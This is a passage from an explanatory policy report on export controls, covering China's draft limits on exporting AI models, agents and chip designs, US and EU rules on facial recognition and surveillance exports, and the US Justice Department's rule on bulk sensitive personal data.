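Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all have more than 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion, but Rong counts it among the world's top ten. However, the draft excludes technology that is already public, so the controls would not cover the published versions of Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. They would cover ERNIE 5.0 because Baidu has kept its weights private.

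The ranking test is the hardest to apply because leaderboards rank models differently, and a model can drop out of the top ten when competitors release better ones. A developer might need a license for a model in March but not in September, even if the model hasn't changed.

The draft would also restrict exports of models of any size based on their training data. It would ban exports of models that provide services after training on China's "core data", and require a license for those trained on "important data". In Chinese law, core data bears on national security, the foundations of the economy or major public interests. Important data is a wider category, covering data that could endanger security, the economy or public health if leaked. A small model trained on detailed records of the power grid could therefore face stricter controls than a much larger one trained on web pages.

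### Agents, data centers, chips and hacking tools

An AI agent carries out a task in several steps, often using other software. The draft would require a license for agent technology that meets every condition in at least one row of this table.

| Ability | Scale | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Splits a task into a chain of at least 20 subtasks | Splits tasks with at least 80 percent accuracy and completes at least 90 percent of subtasks |
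| Teamwork | At least 60 agents work together at once | At least 85 percent consistency, in no more than twice the time a single agent takes |
| Tool use | Supports at least 200 outside tools | Chooses the right tool at least 90 percent of the time, and succeeds at least 90 percent of the time when combining three or more |

These percentages are inexact because an agent's success rate depends on the tasks it is given. The same agent might complete 95 percent of subtasks when booking flights and 60 percent when repairing software. Unless the ministry sets a standard test, an exporter could choose one that its agent fails.

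Agent technology would also need a license if it can make fast decisions in changing situations and beat 90 percent of people at a standard game benchmark. The requirement would apply only if the technology also responds within 200 milliseconds, controls at least ten units, and either plans 20 steps deep or runs ten agents at once. Rong sees this as a control on military technology, but notes that it could cover the software behind game-playing systems from Tencent and NetEase. The companies could still sell the games. The draft would ban exports of agents made mainly for defense, critical infrastructure or core government work if they reach the high-performance limits.

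The entries on computing clusters concern data centers with at least 10,000 AI chips. They cover ways of connecting the chips, dividing up the work and continuing a training run when some chips fail. A Chinese company would need a license to sell a customer in the Gulf a complete plan for such a data center, or to hand over the source code of the data center's management software.

The draft also covers designs for processors and memory, including chips made with 14-nanometer or more advanced processes. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) mentions 2.5D and 3D AI chips, which are made by placing pieces of silicon close together or stacking them. Rong considers the thresholds fairly low and expects them to cover designs by Huawei, Cambricon and the memory maker CXMT. But these companies could still export finished chips. American controls,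 by contrast, restrict both the chips and the means to make them.

Two entries in the draft deal with hacking. One would ban exports of technology that uses AI to write malicious code and keep altering it, which can help malware avoid detection. The other would require a license to export technology that uses AI to find vulnerabilities, which defenders also need to do. Either entry may be hard to apply to a general-purpose model. RANE describes GLM 5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, as almost as good as Anthropic's Mythos at finding software flaws, but it also has many other uses.

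Neither the announcement nor Rong's detailed account of the entries mentions facial recognition, fingerprints or identity documents. A company that sells facial recognition could still need a license if its product contained a restricted model, and China's rules on personal data could limit what it sends abroad.

### Using a model and receiving a copy

A Commerce Ministry spokesperson said that the main question is whether restricted technology moves out of China. Xie and Huang (2026) report in *Commerce Ministry Explains Revisions to the Technology Export Catalogue* that letting foreigners use a restricted model through an app, a website, online software or an API, which lets a customer's programs send requests to the model, would not count as exporting the model's technology. Putting a lightweight version on a user's device would not count either, but installing a restricted model on servers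 abroad generally would.

Suppose a lab in Hangzhou has a private model with 2.5 trillion parameters, trained without core or important data. If a Brazilian retailer uses the model through an API run from servers in China, the lab doesn't need a license because the weights stay in Hangzhou. Copying the model to the lab's own cloud servers in Singapore for faster replies would count as exporting the technology, but the spokesperson said such cases could qualify for automatic licensing, which generally lets a company export as soon as it files the paperwork.

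A Saudi bank then asks the lab to install the model in the bank's data center, so that customer records never leave the building. The bank would receive the weights and could copy or study them. The lab would need an ordinary license, which officials could refuse.

Finally, the lab decides to publish the weights. The draft excludes models that developers have already published, and future releases can get automatic licenses, according to Caixin's *China Restricts or Bans Exports of 40 Technologies in AI, Biomedicine and Solar Power* (2026).

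| What the lab does | License under the draft | Registration until the revised catalogue takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Offers an API from China | No | No, unless the ministry requires it |
| Copies the model to its own cloud abroad | Automatic | Perhaps, if it licenses the model to a foreign subsidiary |
| Installs the model for the Saudi bank | Ordinary | Yes, because it licenses the model for use abroad |
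| Publishes the weights | Automatic | Probably, because an open license permits use abroad |

Publishing the weights would also solve the bank's problem, because the bank could then download and install the model without the lab's help. An ordinary license therefore protects a model only as long as its developer wants to keep it private. The lab would still need a license to give the bank an unpublished, improved version or its training methods.

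Automatic licensing still gives the government some control, because a lab has to tell officials before it publishes a model, and they could later decide that the most capable models no longer qualify. The EAR exclude published weights altogether, but the US government's June 2026 letter to Anthropic was stricter than the Chinese draft about foreigners' use of a model.

The spokesperson's assurance about APIs covered only models that would need a license. The draft would ban exports of models trained on core data, so developers of those models can't assume that foreigners may use them.

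### What the controls are for

The ministry describes the revision as routine and says it isn't aimed at any country. It says it is concerned that criminals or other hostile groups could use AI to attack government systems, defense companies and critical infrastructure. According to Wallstreetcn's *Two Ministries Plan to Ban or Restrict Exports of 40 Technologies* (2026), the ministry also said it had consulted major companies and set specific limits for most of the technologies, and that it would remove outdated ones from the catalogue.

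Preventing misuse explains the entries on hacking, but not those on solar panels or memory chips. The latter entries make more sense as a way to protect Chinese companies' lead, or to keep foreign competitors from buying what they would otherwise have to develop. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) described the proposal as part of China's competition with the United States. Rong, who supports the controls, argues that they give China something to bargain with in international talks on AI. Chinese analysts told Global Times that China used to depend on foreign technology but now exports its own, and needs to keep the most important parts in the country.

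The government also wants the world to use Chinese AI. In a July 2026 episode of the Sinica Podcast with analysts from the consultancy Trivium China, one speaker saw a "very narrowing space" for Chinese models, since it was likely that Washington would block them and Beijing would restrict their export. The speaker added that Xi Jinping had just renewed China's commitment to open-source AI. According to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology*, AI companies had reasons to resist tight limits because downloadable weights had helped them win users abroad, and some in the industry warned regulators about the effects of such limits. Automatic licensing lets the government preserve the advantage of downloadable weights while monitoring what companies release.

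If the ministry applies the draft as its spokesperson described, most foreign users of Chinese AI will notice little change, but start-ups and their investors will be affected more. DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) predicts that Chinese companies expanding abroad will face more clearly defined limits. Clear limits make planning easier, but they also let foreign buyers see which companies they may never be allowed to own. Founders who hope to sell to an American company therefore have a reason to leave China before their technology reaches the thresholds. The outbound investment rules only partly address this, because they can't stop people from starting their next company somewhere else.

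## How are facial recognition and surveillance systems controlled?

The United States requires a license to export the equipment police use to search fingerprint databases, but it has no equivalent control on facial recognition. BIS proposed one in July 2024 and has not finalized it. Since 2019 the government has relied mainly on the Entity List, which limits what Chinese surveillance companies can buy. The European Union doesn't list facial recognition either, but its member states can require a license for some unlisted surveillance products if the buyer may use them for repression.

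Governments restrict AI chips mostly because a rival's military could use them, but they restrict surveillance equipment mostly because a government could use it against its own people. The purpose of the US crime-control rules is "to promote the observance of human rights throughout the world", according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Crime control and detection*.

The Committee to Protect Journalists (2024) and nine other organizations described several abuses in a letter to BIS. In Russia, police stopped Yulia Zhivtsova, a teacher, on a metro platform after matching her face to a picture from an anti-war protest a month earlier. Another protest was taking place that day, and police held her for several hours although she had not planned to attend. In Uganda, the government used facial recognition to find and arrest people who had protested the arrest of an opposition presidential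 candidate.

### Checking one person and searching a crowd

A facial recognition program turns a picture of a face into a list of numbers, called a template, that describes the face's features. It then scores how similar two templates are. If the score is above a threshold the operator has set, the program reports a match.

In one-to-one verification, the program checks a person's claimed identity against a single record, as when it compares a traveler's face with the photo in a passport. In one-to-many identification, it compares an unknown face with every record in a database. A live watchlist search does this for everyone who walks past a camera.

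Searching a crowd produces far more errors, because the number of comparisons grows with both the crowd and the watchlist:

Expected false alarms ≈ people scanned × people on the watchlist × false match rate

Suppose a program wrongly matches two different people once in a million comparisons. If 50,000 people pass a camera in a day and the watchlist has 10,000 names, the program makes 500 million comparisons and raises about 500 false alarms. If 50,000 impostors each tried to get through a passport gate on someone else's document, the same program would make only 50,000 comparisons and would probably stop all of them.

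People also have less choice about being scanned in a crowd than at a passport gate. Travelers at the gate know they are being checked, but someone crossing a square may not know that the police have a camera there.

Controls based on technical features are hard to write because the same software can often identify people either with their permission or secretly. In its 2024 proposal, the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that there was no longer any effective difference between systems that need permission and systems that can work secretly. Regulators therefore have to distinguish products by what their makers designed them to do or by who is buying them.

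### What US law covers now

The oldest US controls on surveillance are the crime-control entries, which also include items such as shotguns and police batons. Three of them cover equipment for identifying people:

| ECCN | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 3A980 | Equipment for identifying people by voice |
| 3A981 | Fingerprint analyzers, automated fingerprint search systems, polygraphs and electronic tags for tracking prisoners |
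| 4A980 | Computers for fingerprint equipment |

Related entries cover software and technology. The text of 3A981 in the regulatory database Base did not mention faces in June 2026. The US list therefore covers voices and fingerprints but not facial recognition, which works best on a crowd.

Exporters need a license to send these items to most countries outside NATO, apart from a few close allies such as Japan and Australia. BIS generally favors approving applications unless there is civil disorder in the region or a risk that someone will use the items to violate human rights, according to the regulation reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Crime control and detection*. China is a major exception because Congress suspended licenses for crime-control equipment for China after the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989. The suspension is still in force unless the president waives it.

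The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) interprets the fingerprint entry, 3A981, by function. Its *Fingerprint Analysis Equipment* explains that the entry is aimed at systems that match unknown prints against a database, which may hold millions of them. The entry includes the fixed or portable stations that capture the prints, but not equipment that verifies a claimed identity, such as a door lock, a laptop's thumb reader or a time clock. Some sensors could go into either kind of product, and BIS recommends that their makers ask it for an official classification.

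#### Human rights review

In October 2020, BIS extended its human rights review beyond crime-control items. It now considers the risk of abuse whenever an item needs a license for any reason other than short supply and the buyer could use it specifically to violate human rights.

This changes how officials judge an application, but it does not require anyone to apply. Suppose the police in Kyrgyzstan want to buy a facial recognition program and a server to run it on. If the server contains advanced AI chips, the supplier needs a license, and BIS can ask how the police will use the chips. If the program runs on an ordinary server, the supplier may not need a license for either, in which case no official reviews the sale.

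#### Network surveillance and phone searches

ECCN 5A001.j covers equipment for monitoring internet traffic on the scale of a national network. It applies only to equipment that examines the content of traffic, extracts messages or other data, and indexes them. The equipment must also be specially designed both to search by personal details, such as a name or phone number, and to map a person's or group's contacts. The entry does not cover a system that a phone company uses only to find network faults.

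BIS has planned a further control on network surveillance equipment, which would apply worldwide to systems that meet certain technical parameters. BIS aimed to issue the rule in July 2025, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025). By mid-2026, the Commerce Department had moved the rule to its list of long-term actions, which it does not expect to take within a year.

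Police tools for copying data from locked phones fall under a different entry, ECCN 5A004.b. According to the eCFR, it covers products that get around a device's access controls and extract the raw contents of its storage. These products are controlled for national security rather than crime control, but officials still consider human rights when they review an application.

### Surveillance companies on the Entity List

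In October 2019, BIS added 28 Chinese organizations to the Entity List for their role in repression in Xinjiang, where the government has detained large numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims. Twenty were police bodies and eight were companies, including the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua and the facial recognition developers SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu. BIS added another facial recognition company, CloudWalk, in 2020 and the camera maker Tiandy in 2022. By July 2024, it had listed 103 organizations on human rights grounds.

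As with NSO Group, the listing restricts what these companies buy, not what they sell. Hikvision can still export a camera system to Uganda if it can build it without restricted American parts.

The effect of being listed has varied with how much a company depends on the West. SenseTime already had a large market in China, and it raised about $740 million by selling shares in Hong Kong in December 2021, two years after BIS listed it. Sandvine, a Canadian company that makes equipment for inspecting internet traffic, had more to lose because it had American owners and many customers in democracies. BIS listed it in February 2024 because Egypt's government had used its products for censorship and mass monitoring. Sandvine promised to leave dozens of undemocratic countries, and BIS removed it from the list that October.

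Licenses for listed companies have since become much harder to get. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025 lists only 16 new licenses in the last three quarters of 2025, all for unusual situations such as closing a business in a sanctioned country. The previous administration had granted more than 2,100, most of them for Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC. BIS added 142 organizations to the list in 2025, but the examples in its report involve computing, weapons and drones, not surveillance of civilians.

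### The July 2024 proposal

BIS proposed to fill the gap for facial recognition by adding the technology to the control list, requiring licenses for sales to police in certain countries, and limiting the help Americans could give to named security agencies.

#### Facial recognition systems and software

The proposal would have added "facial recognition systems" to 3A981, alongside fingerprint equipment. It would also have expanded 3D980, the related software entry, to cover software specially designed to analyze and match facial features. Exporters would have needed a license for the same countries as for other crime-control items. The suspension that followed Tiananmen would probably have applied to exports to China.

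BIS described the control as a narrow one on systems specially designed for mass surveillance and crowd scanning, but the proposed entries were broader. They did not mention crowds or mass surveillance, and a note excluded only products for detection, authentication or access to personal devices and facilities. A program that helps police identify an unknown suspect from a single photograph would probably have needed a license, even though it does not scan crowds.

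The exclusion would have covered phones that unlock when they recognize their owner, cars that start for an authorized driver, and doors that open for employees. It would also have covered cameras that detect people without identifying them.

#### Foreign-security end users

The proposal defined a "foreign-security end user" as any body with authority to arrest, detain, monitor, search or use force as part of its official duties. The definition covered local police, national agencies and private organizations that perform such functions, for which BIS gave the examples of prisons, forensic laboratories and genomic data centers. It excluded ambulance, fire and search-and-rescue services.

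A supplier would have needed a license to send any item on the control list to one of these bodies if the body belonged to a country in Country Group D:5 or E, the latter of which includes Iran and Cuba. BIS would have reviewed applications case by case, with a presumption of denial if the sale posed an unacceptable risk of human rights abuses. The only license exception would have been for certain government uses.

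The control list contains many everyday products, so this requirement would have covered far more than surveillance tools. For example, most laptops are on the list because they contain encryption, but a company can usually send them to Zimbabwe without a license. Under the proposal, it would have needed a license to sell them to the Harare police. An existing control on military buyers covers the national police in China and a few other countries, but in most cases only for a limited set of items.

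The proposed end-user control applied only to items on the control list, so under that control alone, companies could still have exported unlisted facial recognition software to the Chinese police. The proposal also added this software to 3D980, which would have made it subject to the end-user control.

#### Support from Americans

Export controls normally apply to items, but an American can also help a foreign police force by working for it or arranging a purchase from another country. In December 2022, Congress gave BIS authority over Americans' activities relating to foreign security services. A later BIS proposal would have required Americans anywhere in the world to get a license to support a foreign-security end user, but only if BIS had put that end user on the Entity List with a new footnote 8.

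"Support" would have included helping to transfer foreign-made products that are not otherwise subject to the EAR, according to Akin Gump's *Significant New U.S. Person and Other Export Controls Proposed Regarding Military, Intelligence*. An American engineer in Dubai could have needed a license to arrange a shipment of Chinese cameras to a police bureau with that footnote. BIS planned to name these bodies in a separate rule, so this part of the proposal would have had no effect at first.

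On the same day, BIS published a second proposal about military and intelligence buyers. It would have covered intelligence agencies in 45 countries, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, while the control on police covered only about half as many countries.

### Objections from industry and human rights groups

Companies had made their main objections four years earlier, when BIS asked for views on controlling surveillance technology. Eleven of the 22 comments favored controls based on the buyer or the use rather than new entries on the control list. Exporters argued that the technology is widespread and has many harmless uses, so an entry broad enough to stop abuse would also cover ordinary products. Carmakers, for example, were using related technology for keyless entry, and airports were using it for security. Exporters also said that technology changes too quickly for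 a list to keep up.

BIS partly accepted this argument. It proposed an end-user control and excluded authentication, but kept the new list entries. Using both kinds of control seems reasonable, because a control on police in a few countries would miss most of the world's police, and a control on products alone would miss ordinary equipment that supports repression.

Akin Gump warned that the end-user control would require "dramatic expansions" of companies' compliance programs. Suppliers would have had to find out whether a distributor's customer was a prison contractor or a city police department, even when they were selling routine electronics. BIS expected fewer than 200 extra license applications from the whole rule, compared with the roughly 30,500 applications of all kinds it processed in 2025. That estimate looks low for a requirement covering nearly every listed product, unless most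 suppliers stopped selling to police in these countries.

Akin Gump also noted that no other country had announced plans for similar controls. Foreign companies could therefore have taken the business that American companies lost. In a 2019 study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Steven Feldstein found Chinese companies supplying AI surveillance technology in 63 countries and American companies in 32. Ugandan police, for example, used a Huawei system. A US control on facial recognition would not have stopped that sale unless the system depended on American technology covered by a foreign direct product rule.

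The human rights groups supported the proposal but thought it covered too few countries. They asked BIS to extend the control on security agencies to nearly all of Country Group D. They cited Kyrgyzstan, which is in Group D but not in D:5. Its police were expanding their use of facial recognition, and the country had agreed to share with Russia data that could help identify anti-war activists and people avoiding conscription.

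They also asked for a control on "remote biometric identification", meaning technology that picks out a person from a larger group by any physical trait. Besides faces, this would cover eyes, voice and gait (the way a person walks). A government could film people leaving a protest and compare their gaits with a database, even if their faces were covered. Such a control would be harder to evade by switching methods, but it would need a careful definition because hospitals and film studios also analyze how people move.

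Finally, they asked for better data. BIS's most recent country reports covered 2022 and often grouped different products together. Facial recognition also has no customs code, so exporters would probably report it under a catch-all code for storage media or electrical machines. Even if BIS adopted the control, outsiders could see little about how many systems companies were exporting, or to which countries.

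### What happened to the proposal

BIS appears to have stopped work on the proposal, though it has neither finalized it nor publicly withdrawn it under its own title. BIS extended the comment period to October 15, 2024. That December, the Commerce Department's agenda listed the proposal as a rule in its final stage, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews New Emerging Tech Controls, AI Chip Rule* (2024). The next agenda, published under the Trump administration in September 2025, no longer included it among the rules BIS planned to issue.

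That agenda did report the withdrawal of a rule on crime-control items, which has caused some confusion. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Exports, Trade Remedy Proceedings Among Rules on DOC Docket* describes the withdrawn rule as a proposal to add items to the control list and remove others. BIS had listed two human rights rules on its earlier agendas, the July 2024 proposal and one it had never published. The description better fits the unpublished rule, because the July 2024 proposal would only have added items.

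The law firm's summary of the 2026 agenda, *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket*, does not list a rule on facial recognition either, even among the long-term actions. It still lists the proposal on military and intelligence buyers, which the department expected to act on within a year. BIS could revive the controls on facial recognition and police, but after more than two years it would probably ask for new comments first.

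### The EU's rules on cyber-surveillance

The EU's export control list covers some surveillance products, including network monitoring equipment and tools for intrusion software. For unlisted products, the EU relies on Article 5 of its 2021 export control regulation, which applies only to cyber-surveillance items. The regulation defines these as dual-use items specially designed for the covert surveillance of people by monitoring, extracting, collecting or analyzing data from information and telecommunication systems.

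Article 5 can lead to a license requirement in three ways:

1. **The government tells the exporter.** The exporter needs a license if national authorities inform it that the item may be intended for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law.
2. **The exporter finds out.** If its own checks show that the buyer intends such a use, it must notify the authorities, who decide whether to require a license.
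3. **The exporter suspects.** A member state can pass a law that requires a license when an exporter has grounds for suspicion.

The EU duty to notify depends on what the exporter actually knows, so a company that suspects a police force will misuse its product, but has no proof, may have no duty to report it unless its country has adopted a stricter rule. The US definition of "knowledge" is broader and includes awareness that something is highly probable.

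In October 2024, the European Commission published guidelines on how to apply these rules. Under the guidelines, facial recognition does not automatically count as cyber-surveillance, because it has other uses, such as authentication. Software that can analyze stored video may count, but only if its makers specially designed it for covert surveillance. Cameras that film people in public places do not count, because they do not collect data from information or telecommunication systems.

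Surveillance is "covert" if the people being monitored can't readily notice it. Under the guidelines, surveillance in a public place can still be covert, for example if the operator uses the data for a purpose people don't know about. The definition could therefore cover a system that the police present as traffic monitoring but use to follow activists. It would be much harder to apply to a general facial recognition program that the buyer later connects to hidden cameras.

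The 2021 regulation came after several controversial sales. In 2020, Amnesty International reported that the French company Morpho, now part of Idemia, had won a contract in 2015 to supply facial recognition equipment to the Shanghai police. EU law did not require a license for the export. The current regulation would let French authorities intervene in a similar sale, but only if the equipment met the definition of a cyber-surveillance item.

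Governments seem to rarely refuse licenses to export surveillance technology. In 2017, the Dutch news site De Correspondent and other European outlets reported that EU member states had approved 317 applications since 2014 and refused 14, or about 4 percent. Not every country provided data, and companies may not have applied for sales they expected officials to block. The figures also predate Article 5, so they don't show how governments treat unlisted products today. The 2021 regulation requires the Commission to report each year on applications for cyber-surveillance items and the decisions on them.

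### Selling a national digital identity system

Different export rules apply to each part of an identity and surveillance system. Suppose an American company wants to sell a digital identity system to Kyrgyzstan's interior ministry, which runs the police. The system will register seven million people, give them identity cards and let clinics and banks check who they are. The ministry may later connect it to street cameras.

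At enrollment, the ministry takes each person's photograph and fingerprints. To stop anyone from registering twice, the system compares each new set of prints with all those already on file. This is a one-to-many search, so the central system and the capture stations probably come under 3A981, even though their purpose is civil registration. The company needs a license, and BIS will consider whether the police could misuse the system. If the company used only faces to find duplicates, 3A981 would not apply. The 2024 proposal would probably have covered a face-based search too, because such a search identifies people, even though it doesn't involve scanning crowds.

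Identity cards use encryption to protect the holder's data. The encryption controls exclude cards made only for this kind of purpose if users can't access the encryption functions. They also exclude the matching card readers.

**One-to-one verification.** When a patient presents a card at a clinic, a fingerprint reader checks their print against their record. 3A981 does not cover the reader because it verifies a claimed identity. Software that only authenticates people is also mostly free of encryption controls. The 2024 proposal would not have restricted face-based verification.

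A government ministry might ask a company for software that compares everyone on a main square with the photographs in its identity database in real time. The US export control list has no entry for such software, but the company may still need a license if the servers contain advanced AI chips or if a party to the sale is on the Entity List. The 2024 US proposal would have required a license for the software itself.

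An EU company would face different rules for the same sale. The table assumes that the system uses ordinary servers, that no listed company is involved, and that no other control applies.

| Part of the system | US license now? | Under the 2024 proposal | Under EU rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrollment with fingerprint search | Yes | Yes | Normally no license |
| Identity cards and readers | No | No | Normally no license |
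| One-to-one verification | No | No | Normally no license |
| Live watchlist search by face | No | Yes | Only if it is a cyber-surveillance item and Article 5 applies |

The controls on a sale can depend on the buyer's country. Kyrgyzstan is outside Country Group D:5, so the proposed control on security agencies would not have applied to its interior ministry. In Zimbabwe, the proposed control would have covered every part of the system that is on the control list. In China, the post-Tiananmen suspension would normally block the fingerprint equipment, and selling to a listed police bureau would require a license for everything subject to the EAR.

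The company could also divide the project and sell only enrollment and verification. But those parts would give the ministry a photograph of nearly every adult, which a live search needs. The ministry could then buy cameras and matching software from a Chinese company without asking BIS. China's proposed controls on AI technology don't mention facial recognition either. BIS therefore has its best chance to prevent misuse when it reviews the fingerprint system, before the database exists. It could refuse the license or attach conditions on how the ministry uses the system, though it would have trouble enforcing them once the company had delivered everything.

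## How do governments restrict foreign access to identity and biometric data?

The United States prohibits companies from selling large sets of Americans' sensitive data to buyers in six countries, including China and Russia. Companies can still hire employees and contractors there for work involving most kinds of this data, but they must meet security requirements. China reviews large transfers of personal data to any foreign country, while the European Union allows transfers if people's privacy remains protected abroad. These rules cover records about people but not the equipment used to identify them.

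### Why ordinary export controls don't cover the data

The EAR cover goods, software and technology. A database of faces is normally none of these, because it contains facts about people rather than technical know-how.

Data is as easy to copy as software, and a seller can send it abroad without going through customs. The US government therefore regulates the business deals that give foreigners access to the data.

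The Justice Department, not BIS, wrote and enforces the main US rule, 28 CFR part 202. Its legal basis is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the law behind most US sanctions. The department wrote in *Justice Department Implements Critical National Security Program to Protect Americans' Sensitive Data* (2025) that the program establishes "what are effectively export controls".

Officials worry most about foreign intelligence services. The Department of Justice's final rule, *Provisions Pertaining to Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data*, warns of espionage, blackmail, the tracking of officials and soldiers, and the intimidation of journalists and dissidents. In one of its examples, journalists obtained 3.6 billion location points, drawn from advertising IDs on people's devices, from a data broker, a company that trades in personal information. The journalists used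 the points to trace the movements of tens of thousands of military and national security officials, and could work out where the officials lived and worked, their family situations and their hobbies.

AI increases the danger because it can link and search far more records than human analysts can. In 2020, the US National Intelligence Council expected that AI and foreigners' personal data would let China automatically identify people abroad to target with propaganda or censorship.

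### Who counts as a foreign recipient

The rule names six "countries of concern": China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. The eCFR's *Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* still defined all six in July 2026.

An intelligence service would rarely buy data under its own name, so the rule also restricts dealings with "covered persons". The regulation's text, reproduced in ReadRegs' *Access To U.S. Sensitive Personal Data And Government-Related Data* (2025), defines them as:

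- Foreign companies organized or mainly based in a country of concern
- Foreign companies in which countries of concern or covered persons together own 50 percent or more
- Foreigners who live mainly in a country of concern, or who work for its government or for a covered company
- Anyone the Attorney General designates, wherever they are

Nationality matters less under the data rule than under the EAR. A Chinese engineer working in Ohio on a temporary visa counts as a US person under the data rule, so an employer can give the engineer access to sensitive data without meeting any conditions. Under the EAR, showing the same engineer controlled source code could be a deemed export that needs a license.

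An American subsidiary of a Chinese company also counts as a US person if it is organized only under US law, unless the Attorney General designates it. But the subsidiary has to follow the rule too, so it can't sell the data to its parent in China.

### How much data the rule covers

The rule generally applies only to "bulk" data, meaning data on more than a set number of Americans.

| Type of data | Applies to data on more than |
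|---|---|
| Human genomic data | 100 people |
| Other "'omic" data, from large-scale analysis of proteins, RNA or gene regulation | 1,000 people |
| Biometric identifiers | 1,000 people |
| Locations precise to within 1,000 meters | 1,000 devices |
| Health data | 10,000 people |
| Financial data | 10,000 people |
| Covered personal identifiers | 100,000 people |

Biometric identifiers include fingerprints, voice prints, iris scans, gait and facial images enrolled in a biometric system, and the templates the system creates. Covered personal identifiers are mostly combinations, such as a name with a Social Security number. A name with only an address or phone number isn't covered.

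Companies have to add up all their dealings with the same foreign party over 12 months. For example, a company that sends a Chinese contractor templates of 200 new faces a month passes the threshold in the sixth month. If a dataset combines several types of data, the lowest of their thresholds applies.

The restrictions apply to any amount of "government-related data", which includes precise locations within listed sensitive areas and sensitive data that a seller markets as being about current or recent government staff. For example, a broker who advertised the health records of ten "active duty" soldiers could not sell them to a Chinese buyer.

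### Prohibited and restricted transactions

The rule prohibits data brokerage with covered persons. Data brokerage includes selling data, licensing access to it and similar commercial deals in which the recipient did not collect the data directly from the people it describes. The ban also applies to companies that aren't professional data brokers. For example, an app developer breaks it by knowingly installing tracking code that sends bulk sensitive data to a Chinese social media company for targeted advertising.

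Three other kinds of deals are "restricted": hiring a vendor, hiring an employee, and accepting an investment that is more than a passive stake. A company can make these deals without asking the government, but it must follow security requirements from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). These include access controls, encryption, and masking or minimizing the data (Department of Justice, *Justice Department Issues Final Rule to Address Urgent National Security Risks*). The company must also have a written compliance program, undergo an annual independent audit, and keep records for at least ten years (Anderson, Lim and Haylamaz, *Act before the notice arrives*, 2026).

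If a company replaces CISA's requirements with its own safeguards, the deal is prohibited, even if the company believes those safeguards work. The rule also prohibits vendor, employment and investment deals that give covered persons access to bulk genomic or other 'omic data, whatever the security measures.

Under the Justice Department's rule, unlike under BIS licensing, officials normally don't see a restricted deal before it happens. The department can license transactions that the rule would otherwise block, and aims to answer applications within 45 days.

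The rule exempts many routine activities, such as payment processing, phone roaming and payroll. For example, an American manufacturer can send its employees' fingerprints to an affiliate's factory in China so that the employees can enter the building.

### An example with 50,000 faces

Suppose an American company has face templates of 50,000 Americans, or 50 times the threshold.

| What the company does | Result under the rule |
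|---|---|
| Sells the dataset to a company in Shanghai | Prohibited |
| Sells it to a German company that is not a covered person | Allowed if the contract bars resale to covered persons and the seller reports suspected violations |
| Stores it with a Singaporean cloud company that is half owned by a Chinese one | Restricted |
| Gives database access to an engineer living in Shenzhen | Restricted |
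| Gives the same access to a Chinese engineer living in Ohio | Allowed |

Removing names would not change these results, because the rule covers bulk data even if the company has anonymized or encrypted it. This makes sense for faces, since someone with a person's photograph and the right software may be able to find their template without a name.

Selling an encrypted copy to the company in Shanghai is therefore still prohibited. The deals involving the cloud company and the engineer in Shenzhen remain restricted, but encryption can help satisfy CISA's requirements, which aim to keep covered persons from getting the data in usable form. The engineer might be able to maintain the database software, but could not simply receive a password that opens every template.

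The regulation includes a nearly identical case, in which a company turns public photographs from social media into templates to train facial recognition software and hires a project manager who lives in a country of concern. The hire is a restricted transaction. But the rule excludes data that is already lawfully and widely available, so it does little to stop a Chinese company from collecting the same photographs and making its own templates.

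Giving someone a trained AI model can also count as giving them access to its training data. In another of the regulation's examples, a company licenses a chatbot that can reproduce health records from its training data. The company may not license the chatbot to covered persons if it knew or should have known that the chatbot could do this, even if the license doesn't mention the records. By the same reasoning, a company that sells facial recognition software to a Chinese customer should first check whether the customer could extract the templates used in training.

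### Guidance and enforcement since 2025

The rule took effect on April 8, 2025. The Justice Department published a compliance guide and answers to more than 100 common questions. Until July 8, it did not prioritize civil cases against companies making good-faith efforts to comply, according to Orrick's *DOJ begins enforcement of its Data Security Program* (2025). Requirements for due diligence, audits and reporting took effect on October 6, according to Crowell & Moring's *Ready to Know Your Data*.

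The Justice Department has since changed little in the regulation, and the version updated in July 2025 has the same thresholds as the original final rule. In its first addition to the FAQ, the department explained how to report someone else's violation, according to Mondaq's *DOJ Posts New FAQ for the Bulk Data Rule*. McCarter & English's *DOJ Launches New Data Security Program* reported that informants may get a reward if their information leads to penalties of more than $1 million.

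The maximum civil penalty is $377,700 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. A willful violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison.

There is little public sign that the government has used these powers. Anderson and colleagues described enforcement as active in August 2026 but named no Justice Department case. American Legal Blogger's *NSD Flags Its Role as the Front Door* (2026) noted that the department's National Security Division left the rule out of an announcement about the violations it wants companies to disclose voluntarily. The article questioned how far prosecutors were pursuing criminal violations. The omission is weak evidence, since investigations are usually secret and the audit requirement was only about six months old.

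Private plaintiffs have been more visible. The Justice Department's rule doesn't give them a right to sue, so they rely on the Electronic Communications Privacy Act, a wiretapping law. Under that law, a company can usually intercept a communication if one party consents, but not if it does so to commit a crime or another legal wrong. The plaintiffs argue that sending the data to companies linked to China is such a wrong because it breaks the department's rule.

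In June 2026, a federal court in Illinois refused to dismiss one of these cases, against the advertising company Index Exchange. Google faces similar claims, including that it shares users' sensitive information with the Chinese online retailer Temu, according to Law360's *Google Data Sharing With Temu Violates DOJ Rule, Suit Says*. If courts accept the plaintiffs' theory, companies could face large claims even without government action.

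### The separate law on data brokers

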